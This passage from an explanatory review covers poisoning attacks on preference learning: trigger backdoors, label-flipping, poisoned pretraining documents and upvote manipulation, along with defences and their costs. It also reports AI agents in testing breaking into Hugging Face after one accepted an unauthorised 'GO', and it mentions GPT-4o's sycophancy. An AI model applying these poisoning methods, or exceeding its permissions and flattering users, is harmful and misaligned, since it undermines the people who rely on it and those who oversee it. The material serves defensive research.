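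| Rando and Tramèr | Finished language model gives harmful answers after a trigger | About 5% | The backdoor appears |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | 5% | Longer than a clean model's on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model prefers the attacker's kind of text | 1–5% | Prefers it 80–95% of the time |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward model promotes or demotes one answer | 0.3% | 100% success |
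| Wu and colleagues | Finished language model gives one chosen answer | 1% | 93% success, from under 1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward model promotes one movement of a simulated robot | 10% | About 50–90% success |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger, using DPO | 0.5%, carefully selected | About as harmful as with 4% selected at random |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers without a trigger, using DPO | 25%, carefully selected | About as harmful as with 50% selected at random |

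A designer who only checks ordinary accuracy could easily miss these attacks. Rando and Tramèr's reward models remained about 74% accurate on prompts without the trigger, even with 10% of the data poisoned. Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models predicted ordinary preferences as well as before. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, answers became 36% longer on average, while the reward model's accuracy at recognising safer answers fell by only one percentage point. The attacker had chosen to flip labels that would disturb the safety training as little as possible. When the attacker chose labels less carefully, answers were longer than the clean model's on only 57% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7% to 14%, rather than to 10% as in the careful attack.

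### Why some attacks need so little data

An attacker who uses a trigger controls every label that bears directly on it, because nobody else's examples contain the trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's data set, 0.5% amounted to 212 conversations, but no other conversations contained the trigger. An attacker without a trigger has to outweigh honest comparisons of similar answers. This is probably much of the reason that making a model generally harmful took far more data without a trigger than with one (last two rows of the table).

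Wu and colleagues' attacker used no trigger and needed to flip only 0.3% of the labels, because he was trying to change the ranking of just one answer. The same prompts and answers recurred throughout the data set of 30,000 comparisons, so he could concentrate about 90 flipped labels on that answer and others very like it. The 100% success rate comes from a single training run, but the attack also worked on the finished language model.

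The same attack was less effective on simulated robots. With 10% of labels flipped, the attacker's chosen movement beat about 90% of the alternatives in one simulated environment but just over half in two others. In a product recommendation task, flipping 5% of labels was enough for the attack to succeed completely against a neural network, while a simpler linear model withstood it until 10% were flipped. Wu and colleagues also found that a crude method, which flips the comparisons most similar to the target, often matched or beat a method that used the gradient of the learner's error. An annotator could use the crude method without knowing much about the learner.

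Some of the reported effects are smaller than they look, because clean reward models already had similar preferences. On one of Baumgärtner and colleagues' data sets, poisoning increased the average preference for the attacker's text from 22% to 88%. On the other, the preference was 90% after poisoning, but it was already 65% with a clean reward model.

Reinforcement learning can then make a small bias much larger. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' method, the language model generates 32 answers to each prompt and then trains on the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose only 1% of answers contain the text the attacker wants, but the reward model always scores those highest. The chance that at least one of the 32 answers contains the text is about 28%, since $1-0.99^{32}=0.28$, so one round could raise its share of the training data from 1% to 28%. The real increase was smaller because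 the reward model was less consistent, but in most experiments a single round could double the frequency of the attacker's text.

Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, found that corrupting the reward model was easy, but getting the backdoor into the finished language model took about ten times as much poisoned data. The attacker can't write or label answers during the reinforcement learning stage, so the model has to produce harmful answers to prompts with the trigger by itself, and receive high scores for them often enough to learn from them. With 3% of the data poisoned, the backdoor appeared only if training lasted twice as long or the attacker targeted a single topic. Even the estimate that 5% is enough assumes that nobody checks the labels and that both stages use the same prompts.

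Rando and Tramèr suggest that honest disagreement among annotators may also have made the process more robust. Annotators often disagree about which answer is less harmful, so a method can only work if it tolerates many labels that look wrong. Rando and Tramèr did not test this explanation.

### Whether direct preference optimisation is more vulnerable

Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack on DPO needed 0.5% of the data, while Rando and Tramèr's attack on the usual form of RLHF needed at least 4%. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable, but the 4% figure comes from an experiment in which the attacker mostly chose examples at random. When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose examples at random, their attack on DPO also needed 4–5%.

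The improvement came from choosing comparisons that would influence DPO strongly. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, poisoning 0.5% of the data gave a score of 3.4 with selected examples and 2.3 with random ones. At 0.1%, selection made no difference. Rando and Tramèr had also tried selecting the most harmful examples, but it barely helped. So DPO seems more vulnerable to an attacker who can select examples well, but there is little evidence that it is more vulnerable to one who picks them at random.

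Selecting examples well also takes a lot of knowledge. The attacker first trained a clean copy of the model on the whole data set and used it to rank the comparisons. The rankings depended on the model, as the most influential 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral 7B overlapped by 22% with those for Gemma 7B, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. An annotator who sees only his own tasks and doesn't know which model the company is training would find it hard to produce such a ranking. A smaller $\beta$ made the attack more effective, which fits the earlier calculation.

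More recent papers look for general limits. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) notes that earlier research on such attacks was entirely experimental, and begins a theoretical study of the attacker's problem for RLHF and DPO. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers how an attacker could reach his goal by flipping labels at the lowest cost.

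### A near-constant number of documents

Before language models learn from human preferences, they learn to predict text from a large collection of documents, mostly from the public web. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this collection to corrupt a model, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

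For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier study had let the attacker poison 0.1%, which in the largest data set would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller data set. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

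These results fit the idea that a trigger creates a case that the honest data doesn't cover, because more clean text adds no evidence about what should follow the trigger. A fixed number of poisoned documents probably wouldn't be enough to change something the model also learns from many honest documents. In the 70-to-30 example, an attacker must flip 21 labels to reverse the majority if there are 100 comparisons, but 2,001 if there are 10,000 with the same split.

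Rando and Tramèr suggested that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts a model sees, because training twice on data with 3% poisoned was less effective than training once with 5%. But they kept the size of the data set fixed and repeated the same examples, so their experiment couldn't separate the number of different poisoned examples from their share of the data. Souly and colleagues separated the two by varying the amount of clean data.

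Larger models don't seem to be reliably safer. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *PoisonBench* tests 22 widely used models on poisoned preference data in eight scenarios and also reports that increasing a model's size does not always protect it.

Souly and colleagues showed that planting a backdoor may take very few documents, but they studied simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. More complicated behaviours might take more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not show that any of their backdoors would survive the full training that companies give a model before release, so an attacker might not be able to use one against a finished product.

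### Votes from ordinary users

Companies also train models on users' upvotes and downvotes. Users can't write the model's answers or edit its training data, but they choose what to ask and which answers to upvote. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who prompts a model so that it sometimes states a falsehood, and upvotes it when it does.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned from 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of which came from an attacker. One of the attacker's aims was to make the model treat an imaginary animal as real. The model chose the false statement over the true one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had framed the requests. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

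In another test, the attacker spread false financial news. Poisoning raised the rate at which the model chose the false version from 34% to 81%. The rate was still 73% when the attacker's 100 votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. As with the trigger, the ordinary votes were about other things, so Hillel and colleagues suggest that they did little to cancel the attacker's consistent message.

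But in these tests the model only had to choose between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model gave its earlier answers again, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. An attacker who could add examples directly to the training data needed only 200 to raise that figure to 93%, so limiting attackers to votes protected the model considerably.

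It gave much less protection against insecure programming. After the standard 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the model's answers to open programming tasks contained a particular security flaw. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact. If so, a designer shouldn't treat resistance to false facts as evidence of resistance to bad habits.

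The training method also mattered. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs, the researchers reported 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. They call the effects comparable, but these figures are far below the 51% and 65% they had obtained before, which is another reason to doubt that DPO is always the more vulnerable method.

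### Honest errors and real cases

Researchers simulated the attackers in all these preference studies. They altered existing data sets or generated their own feedback, and attacked models they had trained for the purpose. Hillel and colleagues point out that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. The experiments measure what an attacker could do under stated conditions, but not how often anyone tries or how often a company notices.

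Dishonest preferences may be hard to notice because they can look exactly like honest ones. If an annotator labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, someone else can check the picture, but nobody can disprove his claim that he prefers the longer of two answers. Wu and colleagues argue that even manual screening can't reliably separate attackers from people with unusual tastes.

A reward learner can also go wrong without an attacker. A bias that annotators share doesn't cancel out the way random errors tend to. If most annotators find longer answers more convincing, the model will learn to write at length. These annotators are mistaken teachers if they sincerely think that longer answers are more accurate, but closer to indifferent ones if they are just clicking on whatever pleases them.

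One well-known failure of this unintended kind is the sycophancy of OpenAI's deployed model GPT-4o, which had become too eager to flatter and agree with people. OpenAI published an account of it in April 2025, and Hillel and colleagues cite it as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback. A user who upvotes a flattering answer may be reporting a real preference, but the learner errs by treating the upvote as evidence that the answer was good.

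## Defending a learner and what the defence costs

Every defence against misleading teachers relies on an assumption about how they behave, and most have drawbacks even when all the teachers are honest. The easiest one to try is filtering the training data, because it doesn't require changing the learner.

### Removing outliers

A filter scores each training example by how unusual it looks and discards the highest-scoring ones before the learner trains. This defence assumes that a false example has to differ from the honest ones to have much effect. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters on simple classifiers, including one that separates spam from ordinary email. One filter measured each example's distance from the average example with the same label, and another measured the distance to its fifth-nearest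 neighbour. Each filter discarded 5% of the examples with each label, and the filters stopped all the earlier attacks the researchers tried.

They then designed attacks to get past the filters. By adding false examples equal to 3% of the honest data, they raised the error from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used. The attacks were less effective on two sets of images.

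Repetition defeats the neighbour filter. If most reports of a shelf's limit are near 10, a single report of 50 is far from its neighbours. But six identical reports of 50 each have five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the filter accepts them all. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of classifier and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, an attacker can do as much harm by repeating two distinct examples, one with each label, as by using a more varied set. Adding a little random noise hides the repetition. Filters that use averages are harder to fool this way, because 3% of the data barely moves an average. For those filters, the researchers calculated which examples would be accepted and searched among them for the most harmful.

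The attacker knew the honest training data, the training method and the test data. Even when the attacker didn't have the test data, the two strongest attacks on the spam classifier raised its error to 16.5% and 19.0%. A filter that has stopped every known attack may therefore give little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

### How a filter can remove a good lesson

A good teacher's examples also look unusual. In the rectangle game, people who were teaching put their points in the corners. Suppose a learner collects 40 points from a rectangle, 38 from people who clicked anywhere inside it and two from a teacher who chose opposite corners. No point in a rectangle is farther from the centre than a corner. If the average of the 40 points falls at the centre, a filter that discards the 5% farthest from that average will remove the two points that define the rectangle. The remaining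 38 span about 95% of the width and height on average, so the tightest rectangle around them covers only about 90% of the true area.

The loss is larger in the earlier example of a cut-off between 0 and 1, which a teacher could place to within 0.001 with one example on each side. Suppose the learner receives those two examples and 198 random ones. One of the five filters discards the examples that a model trained on all the data fits worst. In honest data, these are usually the ones nearest the cut-off. Discarding 5% of each label removes the teacher's two examples and about eight random ones, which widens the gap around the cut-off from 0.001 to about 0.05.

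The mixed learner, which allows for both helpful and random teachers, would keep the corners because a helpful teacher would probably show them. But it would also keep a false corner from someone who wanted the rectangle to look bigger than it is.

### Using estimates that resist extreme values

A designer can also keep all the data but use an estimate that extreme examples cannot move far. Suppose many people report a shelf's weight limit, and their honest errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A single report of 1,000,000 ruins the mean but hardly affects the median, which is the middle report.

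If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reports are false and every false report is far too high, the median rises to the point that has a fraction $0.5/(1-\varepsilon)$ of the honest reports below it.

| Share of false reports | How far the median moves |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ |
| 45% | 1.34σ |
| More than 50% | As far as the attacker likes |

Collecting more reports does not reduce these shifts if the share of false ones stays the same.

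The median is also less precise when everyone is honest. With $n$ reports, the variance of the mean is $\sigma^2/n$, while that of the median is about $\pi\sigma^2/2n$. Since $\pi/2$ is about 1.57, the median needs about 57% more reports to be as precise as the mean.

Taking a separate median for each feature works badly when there are many features. With 10% of the data false, an attacker can shift each median by $0.14\sigma$. Over 10,000 features, these shifts add up to a distance of $14\sigma$, because distance grows with the square root of the number of features. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a better method, whose error stays within a fixed multiple of $\sigma$ however many features there are, provided more than half the data are honest.

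### A limit that no learner can beat

In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on learning from partly malicious data. To guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the malicious share has to be below

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 5%, that is 4.8%.

Suppose 5% of emails mention invoices, and a learner has to find out whether such emails are spam. It receives 100 honest emails, including five that mention invoices and are correctly labelled. An attacker then adds five invoice emails with the wrong label, which make up 4.8% of the new total of 105. The learner now has five examples for each label and no way to tell which label is correct. If it guesses wrong, it will misclassify 5% of all future emails. Having a thousand times as many emails in the same proportions would not break the tie.

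The limit is what an attacker can always achieve in the worst case, but real learners may do much worse. In Koh and colleagues' spam experiment, the attacker added false examples equal to 3% of the honest data. Under the invoice argument, an error of only 3% would be unavoidable, but the actual error was 24%. Better algorithms might close some of that gap, although Charikar and colleagues cite proofs that finding a good linear classifier is NP-hard once any fixed share of the data is false.

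Kearns and Li's learner can't check any of its examples or tell who supplied them, so the limit may not apply to a learner that can do either.

### A small trusted data set

A single verified email about an invoice would break the tie. Charikar and colleagues studied how much a few verified examples help when most of the other data are false. They assume that a share $\alpha$ of the data is honest and make no assumption about the rest. If $\alpha$ is a half or less, the false data can imitate an honest data set with a different answer, so no method can reliably pick the right one. But a method can often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is possible because false data that resemble the honest data can shift an answer only slightly, while false data that look very different form a separate cluster.

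The learner then uses the verified examples to choose an answer from the list. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If each example rules out half of the remaining answers, three are enough for a list of eight, and ten for a list of 1,024.

The defence makes the learner less accurate. When it estimates an average, the error can grow roughly in proportion to $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data that is honest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is about $2\sigma$ if a quarter of the data are honest and $10\sigma$ if only 1% are. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods could produce only lists of rough estimates, and that a learner choosing from such a list inherits its errors. It looks for methods that produce more accurate lists.

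Verified examples also help only if they cover the case that the attacker chose. For example, verified prompts that lack a backdoor's trigger can't show whether a language model has the backdoor. The method also doesn't fit a helpful teacher's examples, because it counts data as honest only if they are independent draws from the true source, and a teacher who chooses to show corners isn't drawing at random.

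### Weighing each annotator

A learner that knows who supplied each label can give more weight to reliable people. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a way to do this without knowing any of the right answers. The learner first guesses each answer by majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each person is wrong, then guesses the answers again, giving more weight to the reliable people. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

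For a yes-or-no question, the learner should give someone who is right with probability $p$ a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. That is 2.20 for a person who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so the first person outweighs five people like the second. Someone who guesses gets 0. A person who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, so the learner should believe the opposite of what they say.

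*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a reward learner. The method multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model by a weight for each annotator. It learns the weights and rewards together, and does not need two people to label the same comparison. A positive weight means the annotator agrees with the learned rewards, and a negative weight means the learner reverses their labels.

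But if every reward and every weight changes sign, the model predicts the same choices, so the labels alone can't show whether the learner has found what people want or the reverse. Hosseini and colleagues start all the rewards at zero, so that every annotator has equal influence at first and the majority sets the direction. They tested this on simulated annotators, with 200 runs for each group. The table shows how often the learner found the right rewards rather than the reverse.

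| Annotators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators, the method was about 99% accurate whenever reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. When the adversaries were more numerous, it treated them as reliable and inverted the honest labels. Anyone who can open enough accounts can create an adversarial majority.

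In simulated robot tasks with one adversary among four annotators, the method also did better than an ordinary reward learner and two methods that judge each comparison separately. Hosseini and colleagues note that the last two methods were not designed for an annotator who reverses every label.

A single weight per person can't represent someone who is honest about almost everything but dishonest about one topic. An annotator who reverses only the labels that mention one company will keep a high weight. The method in *Users as Annotators* (2025) may share this weakness. It shows users one answer from a stronger language model and one from a weaker model, and treats a preference for the stronger model's answer as a sign that the user is a good judge. Someone who wants to promote a product could earn trust by choosing the better answer whenever the product doesn't come up.

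### Paying for honesty

The defences so far take the labels as given, but a designer can also try to make honest labelling the annotator's best policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who may misreport their preferences to influence the trained model. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

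In one of their examples, two people judge answers by two features, such as detail and warmth. The first person cares only about detail, and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, and answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. The two people's total benefit is 1 from A and 3/4 from B, so a learner that maximises the total chooses A if both are honest. But if the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, this cancels the second person's liking for warmth, and the learner chooses B. Her actual benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the actual total falls from 1 to 3/4.

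Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make an existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that annotators always benefit from exaggerating their preferences in the usual form of RLHF when it does not track who gave which label. Someone who would honestly choose A over B 73% of the time could exaggerate by choosing A 88% of the time, as if the reward gap were twice as large. A larger exaggeration would benefit them even more, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal.

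With $k$ annotators, any fully strategyproof method can produce as little as $1/k$ of the best possible benefit, so with ten annotators it could produce only a tenth. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the policy with the best worst case given the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose a third person shares the second one's taste for warmth. The reported weights on warmth are 0, 1 and 1 if the first person is honest, and −1, 1 and 1 if she exaggerates, so the median is 1 either way.

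With this method, the most that an annotator can gain by lying halves when each annotator labels four times as many comparisons. But the method assumes that rewards depend linearly on known features and that the learner can vary each feature independently, for example by adding detail without reducing warmth. It also needs a lot of data. One part of the limit on its error grows in proportion to the number of annotators, so keeping that part constant with twice as many annotators takes four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues give proofs but no experiments.

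Another option is to pay each person according to how closely their ranking matches that of one randomly chosen peer, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. No one has to know the right ranking. They prove that honest reporting is the best strategy under a broad class of models, including standard ones where people's rankings vary around a shared order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes of this kind, such as the Bayesian truth serum. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead aims to reward honest workers over time with more influence or pay.

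A person who knows that her tastes are unusual might earn more by guessing what her peers will say than by answering honestly. The models with a shared order leave out this case. Payments also don't deter someone who has more to gain elsewhere. If honest work pays $10 and an advertiser offers $50 for favourable labels, a labeller earns more by taking the advertiser's offer.

### Learning less from input that fits no hypothesis

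Honest people can also mislead a learner whose model leaves out something they care about. In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues' *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot arm carries a cup past a person, who pushes the arm to keep it farther from her. The robot's model includes distance from the table but not distance from people. Her push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup lower.

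Bobu and colleagues' robot first checks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change it can measure. Let $u$ be the actual push, $u^*$ the gentlest push with the same effect on the features the robot knows, and $k$ the number of directions in which the person could push. The robot calculates

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Suppose there are two directions, and the person pushes with strength 1 downwards and 3 sideways. A downward push of 1 alone would have brought the cup just as close to the table, so $\hat\beta$ is $2/(2\times9)=0.11$. If she had pushed only 0.5 sideways, $\hat\beta$ would have been 4. The robot treats a low value as a sign that she meant something else, and changes its objective less.

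Twelve people tested the robot on four tasks. When they corrected something it didn't know about, its behaviour ended up significantly closer to what they wanted than that of a robot that learned from every push. When they corrected something it did know about, the two robots did not differ significantly, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a small disadvantage. The participants also reported less unintended learning.

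The method keeps the robot from learning a false lesson, but the robot still doesn't learn that it should keep away from people. It may also ignore someone who pushes clumsily. The method offers no protection against a manipulative teacher who pushes efficiently towards a harmful goal that the robot's model includes, because that correction fits the model.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

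Many robust methods for preference learning assume that labelling errors are random. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend DPO against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In the simple models they analyse, flipping a comparison's label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount that depends on how much the two answers differ. The learner can calculate this amount before training, without knowing which labels are false. Their method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons whose labels would shift the gradient most if flipped, where $K$ is the most labels that the designer thinks an attacker could have flipped. A softer version keeps those comparisons but reduces their weight.

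They trained a model on 160,000 comparisons, 30% of which had flipped labels, and used KL divergence to measure how far it was from a model trained on the clean data.

| Attack | Method | Distance from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the most influential comparisons | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| | Softer version | 0.064 |
| | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Steer the model towards a chosen target | DPO with a penalty for large changes | 0.130 |
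| | Softer version with the same penalty | 0.123 |
| | Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.118 |

The first attack is close to the best case for Trim-K, because the attacker flips the same kind of comparison that the defence removes. The reduction was only 9% against the second attack.

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an attacker and the defence together can shift the gradient. The version that can be calculated in advance is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO, because it always includes the full effect of the comparisons that the defence removes. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, and flipping a label shifts the total by 1 for ten of them and by 0.2 for the other 90. An attacker with ten flips can move ordinary DPO's average gradient by at most $10/100=0.10$. After Trim-K removes the top ten, the attacker can move it by at most $2/90\approx0.02$. But removing ten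 honest comparisons can itself move it by up to 0.12, so the guaranteed limit is 0.14. Trim-K helps only if the removed comparisons are similar enough to the rest that the learner can do without them.

If the designer sets $K$ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if $K$ is too high, the learner loses more honest data. In the experiments with smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack. A method that helped when 30% of labels were false may not help a designer who expects 1% to be false.

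### Honest minorities

Critics object that such defences silence people who are honest but unusual, and the methods described here give some grounds for that concern. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer short answers and 20 prefer long ones. An ordinary reward learner estimates a gap of 1.39 in favour of short answers, which still reflects some disagreement. If a filter discards the 20, the remaining labels are unanimous. A method with negative weights can even count the 20 votes for long answers as votes for short ones. Hosseini and colleagues' method assumes that everyone judges by the same rewards, so it can't distinguish an adversary from someone with the opposite taste.

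The median has a similar effect. In the example with detail and warmth, two of the three people give detail a weight of 0, so the median is 0 and the learner ignores the first person's only concern. An average would have given detail a weight of 1/3.

Filtering can also change the results a lot. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing annotators who gave highly inconsistent answers reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the inconsistent answers weren't real preferences, in which case the filtered verdicts may be better. These figures don't show that the filter removed an honest minority.

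Filtering out annotators who contradict themselves should be fairer to minorities than filtering out those who disagree with other annotators, because a person can hold an unusual view consistently. But a manipulative annotator can consistently promote the same company, so a designer needs evidence besides the labels, such as who is paying the annotator.

If the 20 people who prefer long answers form a clear enough cluster, Charikar and colleagues' short list can include their view alongside the majority's. The designer can then find out who is in the smaller group before deciding whether to train on its labels.

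## Getting language models to weigh advice by its source

Poisoned training data changes a language model before anyone uses it. But while it works, a model also takes in advice and claims from its user, web pages and other models, and its designer can't screen this material in advance.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents passed messages on an improvised message board. One of them had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this for authorisation and ran the code, although the message was no evidence that its sender had any authority. *Under the Influence* gives this exchange as an example of a lack of vigilance.

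### Six models and an adviser

In *Under the Influence*, Sasha Robinson and colleagues measured how much an adviser can help or harm an agent. They gave six recent models three kinds of task:

- follow links to a safe video game download without installing a virus
- pick the best of four listings for an item, one of which is a scam
- pick which of four proposed code changes repairs a security flaw

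Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and wrote a sentence or two of advice before each choice. The researchers instructed it either to argue for the best choice or to steer the agent away from it. In one case, a classic car cost about half as much as similar ones. The benevolent adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low, while the malicious one presented it as a saving of more than $40,000.

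| Task | Cases | Solved with no adviser | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Code | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Listings | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Average of the three tasks | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the average by 40.6 percentage points, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. Agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than if they had picked listings at random, which would be right 25% of the time. Being good at a task did not reliably protect an agent. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 70% to 60% on code, but from 75% to zero on websites. There were only four website cases, so that drop amounts to three cases.

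The researchers then asked each model to rate the recommended action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Harmful recommendations averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54, so the models could tell them apart on average. Yet they often followed the harmful ones when nobody asked for a rating. Some ratings were closer to zero. The right links on the websites scored only 0.05, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful recommendations −0.17.

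Robinson and colleagues attribute the failure to naive trust, which the set-up may have encouraged. The agents' instructions described the advice only as what "another player" thought they should do, and told them to reply with a letter or number and no explanation. An agent that expects other players to be helpful, like a three-year-old who strongly expects help, has little reason to check their advice. Asking for a rating may have prompted a check that the agent would otherwise have skipped.

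### Rating the advice before following it

The researchers' remedy is a "vigilance harness", a program that questions the model several times and combines the answers. It makes three queries, each in a separate context so that the adviser's arguments can't colour the other answers:

1. The first query reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. The second rates that action, giving a value $v$ from −1 to 1, without seeing the advice.
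3. The third chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

The harness treats the rating as evidence about the adviser. If $\lambda$ is its current estimate that the adviser is benevolent, it calculates

$$\ell_{\text{benevolent}}=\frac{1+v}{2},\qquad \ell_{\text{malicious}}=\frac{1-v}{2},$$

$$P=\frac{\ell_{\text{benevolent}}\,\lambda}{\ell_{\text{benevolent}}\,\lambda+\ell_{\text{malicious}}(1-\lambda)},\qquad \lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+\alpha\,|v|\,(P-\lambda).$$

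The first line turns the rating into two likelihoods. $P$ is the result of Bayes' rule, and the last formula moves $\lambda$ part of the way towards it. The step size $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.5, is unrelated to how a teacher picks examples. The harness then weights the agent's own choice by $\tau$, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone, and the adviser's choice by $\lambda_{\text{new}}$. If the two choices differ, it takes the one with more weight.

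Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, as it did in the experiments, and the model rates the recommended action at −0.47. Then $P$ is 0.265 and $\lambda$ falls to 0.445. A rating of 0.54 would raise it to 0.573. An agent that succeeds 71% of the time alone would overrule the adviser in both cases. For a first piece of advice the formulas reduce to

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=0.5\pm\frac{v^2}{4},$$

with a plus for a positive rating and a minus for a negative one. With $\tau=0.71$, the rating would have to exceed 0.92 before the agent gave way.

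The code and listing tasks have one choice per case, so this formula should predict how the harness behaves on them if $\lambda$ is reset for each case. The reported results fit this prediction. This table averages the results across the two tasks.

| Setting | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 31% | 95% |
| τ = 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| τ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% |
| τ = the model's estimated ability | 65% | 78% |
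| τ = 0.8 | 67% | 69% |

One piece of advice can't push $\lambda$ below 0.25 or above 0.75, so the agent follows every adviser at $\tau=0.2$ and ignores them all at $\tau=0.8$, where it scores about the same as it would alone. At $\tau=0.5$, it follows any recommendation that it rates above zero. On these two tasks, this rule did better than no harness, whichever adviser the agent had.

The harness failed on the websites, where agents with a benevolent adviser solved only 33% of cases at $\tau=0.5$, compared with 83% without it. The models had rated even the right links close to zero, probably because everything around those links looked dangerous. The harness depends on accurate ratings. In an extra test on a box-pushing puzzle, where models rated bad moves less accurately, a plain warning gave more protection than the harness.

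### When the harness pays

The main results set $\tau$ to each model's estimated ability. Under malicious advice, the harness raised the average solve rate by 36.4 points. Under benevolent advice, it lowered the rate by 17.2. If a share $p$ of advisers is malicious, the harness is worth having when

$$36.4\,p>17.2\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{17.2}{36.4+17.2}\approx0.32.$$

Robinson and colleagues also warned the agent in its instructions that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and told it to follow the recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was right. The warning raised performance by 18.1 points under malicious advice and lowered it by 15.6 under benevolent advice, so it helps on average only if more than 46% of advisers are malicious.

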